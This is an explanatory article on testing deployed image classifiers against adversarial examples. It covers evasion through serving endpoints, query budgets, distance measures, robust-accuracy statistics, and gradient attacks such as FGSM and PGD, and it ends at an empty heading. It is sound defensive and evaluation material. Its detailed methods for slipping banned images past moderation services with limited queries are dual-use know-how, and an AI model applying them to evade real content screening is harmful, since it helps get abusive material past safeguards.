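# Adversarial robustness testing of deployed classifiers and access controls for model serving endpoints

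## What adversarial examples and model serving endpoints are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one or more of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "weapon" or "nothing objectionable" for a photograph. Developers build most modern classifiers by machine learning, adjusting a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the output matches the correct category on many labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make the classifier misclassify it. A model serving endpoint is the network address at which software accepts inputs and returns the model's predictions. An outside attacker usually has to send the altered input to such an endpoint, directly or through a website that uses it, so the endpoint's settings affect which attacks can work.

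*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found that they could compute such inputs from a neural network's gradients. These gradients measure how much the model's error changes when any one number in the input changes slightly.

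Suppose a company screens images for other businesses. One customer, a discussion forum, sends the company's endpoint every photo its members upload. The response lists categories of banned content with a confidence score for each, and the forum hides the photo if a score is high enough. The forum has an account with the service and can read the scores, while the member who uploaded the photo learns only whether it appeared.

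### Scores, labels and thresholds

The model computes a numerical score for each category, and a separate rule turns the scores into labels. In some systems, the category with the highest score becomes the label. Screening services more often apply a decision threshold and report every category whose score reaches it, since a photo can be both violent and obscene. Lowering the threshold catches more banned photos but also hides more permitted ones.

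Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, gives each moderation label a confidence between 0 and 100. It returns only labels at 50 or above unless the caller sets a different minimum, according to the AWS documentation page *ModerationLabel*. The sample response in AWS's *detect-moderation-labels* gives the top label for a file named "gun.jpg" a confidence of 97.29618072509766. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a coarser service, which rates each image for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content using one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The fourteen decimal places in Amazon's sample are of little use to an honest customer, but an attacker can use them, as explained below.

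### Errors by chance and errors by search

Every classifier makes mistakes, even when no one is attacking it. In HUMAN Protocol's *google cloud vision evaluation 2025 vs 2026*, a customer's small trial of the Google service, the service rated a harmless picture of a mouse as "possible" violence. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, classifies such errors as inherent risk and reserves the term adversarial risk for deliberate acts by motivated people.

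The distinction matters because the usual measure of quality covers only the inherent kind. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, is an average over photos as they happen to arrive. At 99 percent, the classifier gets one ordinary photo in a hundred wrong. An attacker starts from a particular photo, normally one that the classifier gets right, and looks for a similar image that it gets wrong. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Even if the attacker may only raise each number by one step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, there are 3 to the power of 150,528 variants, and a person could hardly tell any of them from the original. A million random variants might all be classified correctly, but a directed search uses each result to choose the next variant and can find errors that random trials would almost never hit.

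Let f(x) be the classifier's label for input x and c(x) the true one. The attacker wants a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x) or, in a targeted attack, such that f(x + δ) equals a particular wrong label. The size of δ must stay within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the test allows. The change must also leave the true label the same, so c(x + δ) = c(x). Most work on black-box attacks against image classifiers leaves this assumption implicit, but *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 such attacks, states it explicitly. If a forum member paints over the gun in a photo, the classifier is right to let the photo through, and the photo is not an adversarial example.

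Real attackers often use cruder methods than mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. A test limited to tiny, optimised changes would have missed these examples.

### Evasion and the other attacks

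An evasion attack changes the input at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal (disrupting availability, violating the integrity of predictions or compromising privacy), and what the attacker knows and can control. The table applies their classes to the image-screening service.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Goal | At the image-screening service |
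|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of an input, often with query access | Integrity | A member alters a banned photo so that it passes |
| Poisoning | Training | Control of training data, the model or its code | Availability or integrity | Someone plants mislabelled photos in the data from which the company retrains |
| Attacks on training data | Deployment | Usually query access | Privacy | A customer works out whether a certain photo was in the training set |
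| Model extraction | Deployment | Query access | Privacy | A customer trains a copy of the model from its answers |
| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Query access | Availability | Someone sends images that take unusually long to process |

These classes overlap somewhat. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training photos and later adds it to a banned photo, so the attack needs control at both stages. NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack because it exposes confidential facts about the model, but many attackers copy a model only to improve their evasion attacks. The taxonomy also gives each class an identifier (NISTAML.022 for evasion, NISTAML.025 for its black-box form), which is useful in test reports. The publication page for Vassilev and colleagues lists an error on page x, where the index of identifiers begins, so anyone citing them should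 check NIST's corrections first.

### The path of one request

Serving products name their parts differently, but a request passes through much the same steps in most of them. This description follows KServe's *Data Plane*, the documentation of an open-source serving system, for the inner steps and Arrikto's *Serving Architecture*, an older vendor guide, for the outer ones.

1. The client, here the forum's server, packs the photo into a request and attaches a credential for its account. The forum controls the whole request. The member controls only the photo, and less than that if the forum recompresses uploads before it sends them on.
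2. The network carries the request to the endpoint's address, often by way of a load balancer that spreads traffic over several machines. An outsider can see the address and time the responses, and can try to connect from elsewhere.
3. The API gateway checks the caller's identity, applies limits and forwards the request. An outsider sees refusals and can often tell from the error whether the credential or a limit caused them. Opening more accounts is an obvious way around a limit per account.
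4. The serving software passes the request to the right version of the model. KServe can also offer interfaces that list the models, describe them, report whether they are ready or return an explanation with each prediction. An outsider who can reach these learns things that no prediction would reveal.
5. Preprocessing decodes the image file into pixel values, then crops or resizes the picture to the dimensions that the model expects. None of this is visible from outside, though an attacker can infer much of it from the answers.
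6. The model computes its scores. Its parameters and gradients stay on the server.
7. The decision threshold turns scores into labels. In Rekognition the caller sets the minimum, so a customer who asks for a minimum of zero can watch low scores as well as high ones. If the company fixes the threshold, an attacker has to find it by trial.
8. The response returns to the forum with labels, scores and sometimes a version number for the model. The forum then shows the photo or hides it, and this one fact is all that reaches the member.

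### Why a laboratory copy behaves differently

Many tests cover step 6 alone. The tester loads the model on a separate machine and attacks it there, without the steps around it.

Even with no attacker present, a classifier's accuracy depends on the software and hardware that run it. *SysNoise* (2023) measured this by training image classifiers with one set of software and running them with another. Common libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, resizing methods differ, and some chips store numbers with less precision. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a clean accuracy of 76.39 percent in its original setting. It lost about one percentage point from a change of decoder and 3.95 points from all the mismatches together. A very small model lost 9.97 points. Such mismatches probably affect adversarial examples more than ordinary photos, because many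 adversarial examples lie only just on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels.

Preprocessing matters much more for attacks that work through the endpoint. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) ran attacks that use only the predicted label against a bare classifier and against one with a preprocessing step, such as resizing or compression, in front of it. Adding the step raised the average change needed to cause an error from 3.7 to as much as 28.5, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

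This happens because the attacker wastes effort on pixels that never reach the model. If the service shrinks a photo from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each block, it discards about 95 percent of the pixels, and the attacker's changes to those have no effect. Different queries can then reach the model as the same image and return the same answer. Under this kind of resizing, the change needed for the widely used HopSkipJump attack grew from 3.6 to 16.5. That increase, a factor of 4.6, is almost exactly the ratio of 1024 to 224.

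This preprocessing does not count as a defence, because Sitawarin and colleagues could often identify it with a few hundred queries. An attacker has to do this only once and can then use the result on many images. Attacks designed with that knowledge regained their effectiveness. Where the service cropped images from 256 to 224 pixels a side, HopSkipJump needed a change of 4.2 without the knowledge and 3.6 with it, and 3.6 is also what it needed against the model without preprocessing.

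Testing the model alone can also raise false alarms. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) examines a classifier of signals from particle-accelerator equipment. An attack on the preprocessed signal can produce values that the deployed preprocessing could never output, so no real input corresponds to them. The paper addresses this by building the preprocessing into the model as an extra layer and letting the attack change the raw signal. Testing the model alone also misses some weaknesses entirely. In an image-scaling attack, the photo looks innocent at the size the model receives but quite different at full size, so the model labels the small version correctly and the forum publishes the harmful full-size one.

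Test results also go out of date. In the HUMAN Protocol trial, Google's service flagged a picture of violence between people in 2025 but did not flag it in 2026. One picture is weak evidence, but customers of a hosted service do not control when its model changes.

### What the attacker knows and what comes back

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack relies only on the endpoint's answers or on another model. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when an attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Few outsiders have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying it as a way to test a system against the worst case. At the image-screening service, the company's testers can run white-box attacks, while the forum and its members have different levels of black-box access.

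The grades differ in how much feedback they give an attacker. Suppose a banned photo scores 97.30 and the forum hides anything at 50 or above. An attacker with the forum's credentials alters a few pixels, sees the score fall to 97.21, and keeps the alteration. This is a score-based attack, and the decimals make even tiny progress visible. A forum member sees "hidden" both times and so can't tell whether the alteration helped. Google's five phrases give more feedback than that but less than a numerical score, because the attacker notices progress only when the rating drops a whole step.

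Members can still mount a label-only attack. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced this type of attack for deep networks and called it a decision-based attack. Unlike the usual method, it starts with an image altered so heavily that the classifier already gets it wrong, then reduces the alteration step by step, keeping only the versions that still cause the error.

It is not obvious how much protection withholding scores provides. Suya and colleagues distinguish between endpoints that return only a label, scores for the few most likely categories, or scores for every category. They found only one earlier attack designed for the second type, although it is common in commercial services. They built a stronger attack and allowed it 100,000 queries per image with the top score visible, but an existing attack that used only labels mostly outperformed it. Researchers have probably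 not yet learned to exploit partial scores well, so this result is not a good reason to assume that partial scores are safe to release.

### Why testing and access control belong together

Access settings determine which attacks are possible, and only a test can show how much protection a given setting provides. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A caller allowed one request per second could send 1,000 queries in about 17 minutes, while a forum member limited to ten photo uploads a day would need 100 days to send as many to the same classifier.

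Raw query counts may understate the attacker's difficulty. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* points out that some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. A query that the classifier flags as bad can lead to throttling or a suspended account, and existing label-only attacks send large numbers of these. A member who uploads 500 versions of a banned photo, most of them refused, is unlikely to keep the account. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also supports cutting off callers after several wrong inputs, because attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt.

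None of this helps against a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and sends it to the target once. Researchers used such a substitute to evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A rate limit can slow an attacker who trains the substitute on the endpoint's answers. It has no effect if the attacker trains the substitute on public data, and the outcome then depends on the classifier's own robustness. The company therefore needs to measure the same service with and without scores, within the number of queries that each kind of caller can actually send, and with no queries before the final one.

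## Specifying the attacker, the allowed changes and the pass mark

A robustness score such as 74 percent means little unless the tester specifies who the attacker is, what they may change and how often they may try. The tester should write these choices down before running any attack, because someone who has already seen the result may be tempted to choose limits that make it look better.

### The attacker and permission to test

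The specification should start with the attacker's goal. For the image-screening service, the member needs every banned category to score below the threshold, and the test should count only that as a success. Neither an untargeted nor a targeted attack quite fits this goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, such as labeling an altered photo of a gun "violence" instead of "weapon", but the forum would still hide that photo.

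The plan should also specify where the original image comes from. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers who choose their starting point from those who have to work with an image they are given. A member who wants to publish one particular photo has to start from that photo, while one who would be happy with any picture of a gun can try fifty and keep whichever gets through most easily. Robust accuracy averages over photos, so it understates the danger from an attacker who can choose among them.

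The specification should next state the attacker's knowledge (parameters, scores or only labels, and whether they know the preprocessing) and the query budget, which should follow from the endpoint's real limits. A member with ten uploads a day has 300 queries in a month, or 1,500 with five accounts. Someone using the forum's credentials at one request per second has 86,400 in a day. Published query counts may include more than requests to an endpoint. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts every forward and backward pass as a query. A backward pass computes gradients, which an ordinary endpoint doesn't return, so 4,000 of these queries can't be treated as 4,000 requests.

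If someone else hosts the service, the tester also needs permission. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* lets customers run penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) on their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval for listed services. Guidance quoted in *aws security@amazon*, a thread on AWS's question forum, adds that customers may not assess the security of the AWS services themselves. On that reading, a company may attack its own classifier on a machine it rents from AWS, subject to the list, but should ask before attacking Rekognition. It helps to agree the accounts, dates and request rate in writing, since thousands of near-identical photos look like a real attack.

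### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually measure a change with one of four distances. For example, a picture might have four grey pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An attacker changes them to 103, 150, 196 and 50, so the individual changes are +3, 0, −4 and 0.

- **l0** counts the values that changed, which gives 2.
- **l1** adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
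- **l2** is the straight-line distance: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- **l∞** is the largest single change, which is 4.

For p ≥ 1, the lp norm is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and l∞ is its limit as p grows. A colour pixel has three values, so testers who use l0 should specify whether they are counting pixels or values.

Most software rescales pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. An l∞ limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight steps, about 3 percent of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photo at once.

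Budgets for different distances are not interchangeable. If every value in that photo moves by eight steps, the l2 distance is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, Scionis and colleagues use reference budgets of 40 for l1, 3.0 for l2 and 4/255 for l∞. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photos in ten categories, they use 12, 0.5 and 8/255. These conventions make papers comparable, but they are not based on what a forum member can do.

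### Whether people notice

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, so people may notice a change even when it is within a small ε.

A slight rotation or shift alters almost every pixel value but leaves a picture looking much the same, so two pictures can look alike without having similar pixel values. In one example, a classifier mistook a transformed photo of a dog for a cat. The photo differed from the original in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values, and the largest change was at least 87 percent of the full range.

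To show that it is not sufficient, they asked 399 people to label small images. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and others saw images altered to mislead people as well as the classifier. Changing about 4 percent of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits reduced the share that people labelled correctly to 3 percent. Such images arguably no longer count as adversarial examples, because their true label has changed.

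Visibility also varies widely at the same ε. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged photos of birds and spotted more than 80 percent of the attacked ones at 8/255, but did poorly at the smallest budgets. For photos of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports chance performance at 4/255, 60.8 percent correct at 8/255 and 88.3 percent at 16/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower figures for its own attack, with participants flagging 27.4 percent of the altered images at 8/255 and 42 percent at 16/255.

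The pictures and instructions differed between these studies, but the choice of attack matters too. In another experiment in *Pushing the Frontier*, ten people each had to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40. The researchers had attacked all 40 with the same budget of 16 steps. Participants picked 84 percent of the images from one attack and about 30 percent from another. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these rates can only rank the attacks, not measure how often a person would notice one unprompted.

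*RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, avoids the word "imperceptible" and reports measured distortion alongside ε. Its images have an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.85 at ε = 8/255 and 0.47 at ε = 32/255, where 1 means the images are identical.

Requiring changes to be imperceptible may be wrong for the forum, because readers never see the original photo and the member only needs the gun to remain recognisable. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* treats this as a separate case, in which the attacker may make any change that preserves the content. Visible noise matters mainly if a moderator looks at photos before the forum publishes them.

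### Compression, detectors and human inspection

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) proposed that an adversarial image used outside the laboratory should still work after compression, escape automatic detectors and look unaltered to people. They tested four score-based attacks, including their own, ECLIPSE. Each attack had to make a classifier label photos of cats as dogs.

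The tests of the first two properties allowed an l∞ change of 0.1, or about 25 steps, and the detection test used 150 images per attack. The detector checked each image's frequency spectrum for unusual patterns. For the third property, the allowed change was 0.05, and 127 people rated images from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered). The detector column in the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

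| Attack | Lost under 0.05 of confidence after JPEG compression | Lost under 0.3 | Detector's AUC | Ratings of 0 or 1 from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

No attack ranked first on every measure. SimBA-DCT's changes were the hardest for people to see, but JPEG compression made nearly all of its adversarial images ineffective, which matters if the forum recompresses uploads.

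Panebianco and colleagues describe the 89 percent figure for ECLIPSE as adversarial success after compression, which seems too generous. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so a score that then drops by nearly 0.3 may end up not far above 0.2, and the classifier may well call the image a cat again. The share of images that still fool the classifier could be much lower than 89 percent. The study also covers only one pair of animals, and the survey went out through student mailing lists and social media. People who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to every kind of image, including the unaltered ones, so a survey like this needs unaltered images for comparison.

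ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries. That takes about two and a quarter hours at one request per second, but would take more than two years at ten uploads a day, even if forum members could see the scores.

### Accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The denominator includes inputs that it misclassified before the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack causes the intended error, but the denominator varies between papers.

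Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photos right before an attack and 600 right after it, so its clean accuracy is 90 percent and its robust accuracy is 60 percent. The attack has turned 300 of the 900 correct answers into errors, a success rate of one third. In general, this rate is 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy). *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same denominator to report the share of inputs that survive. The formula in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) instead divides all errors within the budget by all inputs, which gives 400/1,000, or 40 percent. If a report gives only an attack success rate of 40 percent for a classifier with 90 percent clean accuracy, the robust accuracy could therefore be 54 percent under the first formula or 60 percent under the second.

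Both measures depend on ε, so it is better to plot robust accuracy against ε. For each input x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change found that causes an error, or zero if the classifier was already wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of inputs with d(x) > ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows. The figures below, from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training*, are for three versions of one CIFAR-10 classifier. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples, and the salience-preserving variant is meant to keep the most informative parts of each training image intact.

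| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Salience-preserving | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

The salience-preserving model does better at 1/255, about the same at 2/255 and nine points worse at 8/255. A tester who looked only at 8/255 would reject it, even though it does better on the smallest changes, which people notice least.

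Such crossings are common enough to change published rankings. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of l2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under l∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. But they observed only one pair whose l∞ curves crossed above the usual budget, so many of the l∞ rank changes probably happen below it. They also propose a single score based on the area under the whole curve, but note that an area can't show whether a model is weak against small changes or large ones. For a pass mark, it seems more useful to name two or three budgets and require a result at each.

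### Sampling error

A test on a sample of photos only estimates robust accuracy. If the measured robust accuracy is p on n independent photos, the 95 percent interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 74 percent, the margin is about ±2.7 percentage points for 1,000 photos and ±6.1 for 200, so a tester with 200 photos could not reliably tell a classifier at 74 percent from one at 70 percent. Comparing two classifiers on the same photos helps because part of the sampling error cancels out.

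The formula breaks down when the attack never succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true success rate is r, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5 percent when r is about 1 percent, so 1 percent is the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failures in a row. The attempts must use different photos drawn at random, since 300 variants of one photo are not independent. Even at a rate of 1 percent, a persistent attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

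These intervals cover only the chance error from sampling the photos, and only for the attack that the tester ran. Huang and colleagues found that running the same attack for longer can greatly change the result. They attacked 42 image classifiers with PGD, a white-box method that improves the altered image in steps. After 10 steps, one model still correctly classified 60.1 percent of the inputs it had classified correctly before the attack, with a sampling error of only about three points. After 200 steps, this fell to 8.4 percent. Another model lost just 2.0 points from the same increase in steps, and across all 42, the result at 10 steps was essentially no use for predicting which models would collapse. The longer attack took 41 hours of computing on graphics processors instead of about two, so testers are tempted to stop early.

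### Deriving the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much harm an error does. Suppose forum members deliberately alter 200 banned photos a month, and after complaints moderators can remove 30 of them quickly enough to keep the harm acceptable to the forum. The service may then let through 15 percent of the altered photos, so it needs a robust accuracy of at least 85 percent on banned photos. With 1,000 test photos, the company should require a measured accuracy of just over 87 percent, so that the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies above 85 percent.

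This calculation must exclude harmless photos, because if they made up 97 percent of the test photos, the service could score 97 percent even though every attack on a banned photo succeeded. Wrongly hiding harmless photos also does harm and needs a separate limit. Without one, the company could pass by lowering the threshold until the service hid almost everything.

The pass mark also depends on the category. A forum might accept 15 percent for mild nudity and only one in 1,000 for images of child abuse. Current classifiers are probably far from the stricter figure against a white-box attacker. The best of the ten ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 54.1 percent at 4/255. Telling banned from permitted photos may be easier than sorting photos into 1,000 categories, but it would have to be vastly easier for a classifier to meet the stricter figure. For images of child abuse,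 the company would need human review or another safeguard whatever the test result.

The 200 altered photos come from members, so the 85 percent pass mark should apply to attacks that members can make. They can send about 300 label-only queries each month or submit an image prepared on a substitute model. The company can set a different mark for callers who see scores and use the white-box result as a warning of what might happen if the model leaked.

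A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one because, as Scionis and colleagues point out, further attacks can only lower a measured curve. If a quick attack brings the classifier below the pass mark, the company can reject it without running a longer test, but if the classifier passes, the company still has to run the longer test.

### More than one kind of change

A classifier can pass at every ε under one distance measure and still fail badly when the attacker changes the image in another way. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) noted that models hardened against l∞ changes were still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

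In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 hardened CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each. They compared each model's accuracy under an attack with that of a small model trained specifically against that attack; a score of 100 means the two are equal. The best average over all 180 attacks was 67.76. When they scored each model only on its worst attack, the best result was 3.30. Attacks that moved pixels around were generally the hardest to resist.

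The newer results from Scionis and colleagues show the same weakness among the standard distances. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first over the whole l∞ curve kept 66.7 percent at 8/255, but only 7.8 percent at an l1 distance of 12. Part of the drop could be because the l1 budget is harsher, but a model trained against l1 changes kept 51.7 percent at that same budget and only 35.7 percent under l∞. Training on l1, l2 and l∞ changes together gave 40.3 percent under l1 and 36.0 percent under l∞, which was below the l1-trained model under l1 and below the top-ranked model under l∞. Three related ImageNet models were exceptions and ranked near the top under all four distances, although even they kept only about 27 to 31 percent at the l2 budget.

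The image-screening company should therefore list the changes that members are likely to make, such as added noise, cropping, rotation and stickers, and test each of them. Separate scores for each change can understate the combined risk. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 percent of photos under each of three kinds of change. If it gets the same photos wrong each time, 80 percent of photos withstand all three changes, but if it gets entirely different photos wrong each time, only 40 percent do. A member can pick whichever change works, so the tester should record results for each photo and count a photo as safe only if every attack on it failed.

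## Attacking the classifier with access to its gradients

### Why owners should test with more access than attackers have

The main reason to test the image-screening service with white-box attacks is that gradients make the search much faster, even though forum members see only whether a photo appeared. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all 150,528 values of a photo. An outsider who sees scores could estimate it by changing one value at a time, which takes 150,529 requests, including one for the original photo. That is nearly 42 hours at one request per second, or 41 years at ten a day, for a single step of the attack. Practical black-box attacks need far fewer queries, but they still use them to get information that the owner can compute directly. A white-box test can therefore expose a weakness that a black-box test missed only because it ran out of queries.

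In two published tests, attacks that used the classifier's gradients reduced its accuracy more than attacks that did not. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 46 percent accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64 percent under black-box and transfer attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein attacked a model from the same work using the score-based Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image. The model kept 53.10 percent accuracy, which fell to 44.04 percent when they added gradient-based attacks.

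Even when the gradients are available, an attack that ignores them can work better than one that follows them. On eight of the nine handwritten-digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused more errors than any of their gradient-based attacks. A classifier's owner should therefore run both kinds.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest white-box attack can be derived from a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs. Suppose a model takes three input values between 0 and 1, has the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and labels an input "banned" if the weighted sum is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the model labels it "banned".

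An attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.2 and wants the lowest possible score. Each value contributes to the sum separately, so the attacker lowers values with positive weights by 0.2 and raises values with negative weights by 0.2. The input becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.0) and the score becomes 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.0 = −0.2, so the input gets through. In symbols, x′ = x − ε · sign(w). The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, which is the largest drop possible within the limit.

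A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but close to a particular input the gradient plays the part of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's confidence in the true label y falls, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign is now plus because the attacker wants to raise the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass.

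The same arithmetic explains why changes too small to see can have a large effect. If a linear model has n weights with an average size of m, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n. With 150,528 weights averaging 0.001 and a change of one grey level per value (ε = 1/255), the score moves by about 0.59, enough to overturn a score of 0.5, although each value contributes only about four millionths on average. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by ε × m × √n if all the weights are equally large, or about 0.0015 here, 388 times less than the attack.

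Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, having found networks to be less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that the wrong category's raw score rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version. Both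 findings could be true if the score's path has many small bends that largely even out. The gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide to what happens a full ε away, so a failed FGSM attack is very weak evidence of robustness.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an l∞ budget, each step is

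xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget if a step has taken it outside. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. For a red value of 120 and a budget of eight grey levels, it works like this:

1. **Random start.** The attack adds a random amount between −ε and ε to every value in the photo. The red value might start at 125.
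2. **Gradient.** The software computes the gradient of the loss at the current image. If the service resizes photos, the gradient should pass through the resizing as well.
3. **Update.** Every value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. With α at two levels, the red value goes from 125 to 127.
4. **Projection.** Another step in the same direction would take the value to 129, but the budget allows only 112 to 128, so the attack sets it to 128. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255. Under an l2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.
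5. **Repetition.** The attack repeats the gradient, update and projection for a fixed number of steps.
6. **Restarts.** The attack runs again from new random starts, and the tester counts the photo as misclassified if any run causes an error.

Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε and three restarts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small study of classifiers for pictures of clothing. With a budget of eight grey levels, each step is two levels. Twenty steps can cover 40 levels, while the allowed range is only 16 wide, so the attack has room to change direction. It needs 60 forward and 60 backward passes per photo, which takes little time on the company's own machine.

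Durgule found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. That alone doesn't show that the attack found the highest loss, since Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off below what a better search can reach. Huang and colleagues also saw one model collapse between 10 and 200 steps, which is another reason to run at least one much longer attack.

Running an attack from several starting points tests whether the result depends on where it began. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, five from each of two datasets. The final losses for each image clustered closely, with no unusually high ones. They conjectured that a model hardened against PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 classifier, whose robust accuracy fell only from 46 to 44 percent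 under later attacks, but badly for many other defences, whose robust accuracy plain PGD greatly overestimated.

### Auto-PGD and the choice of loss

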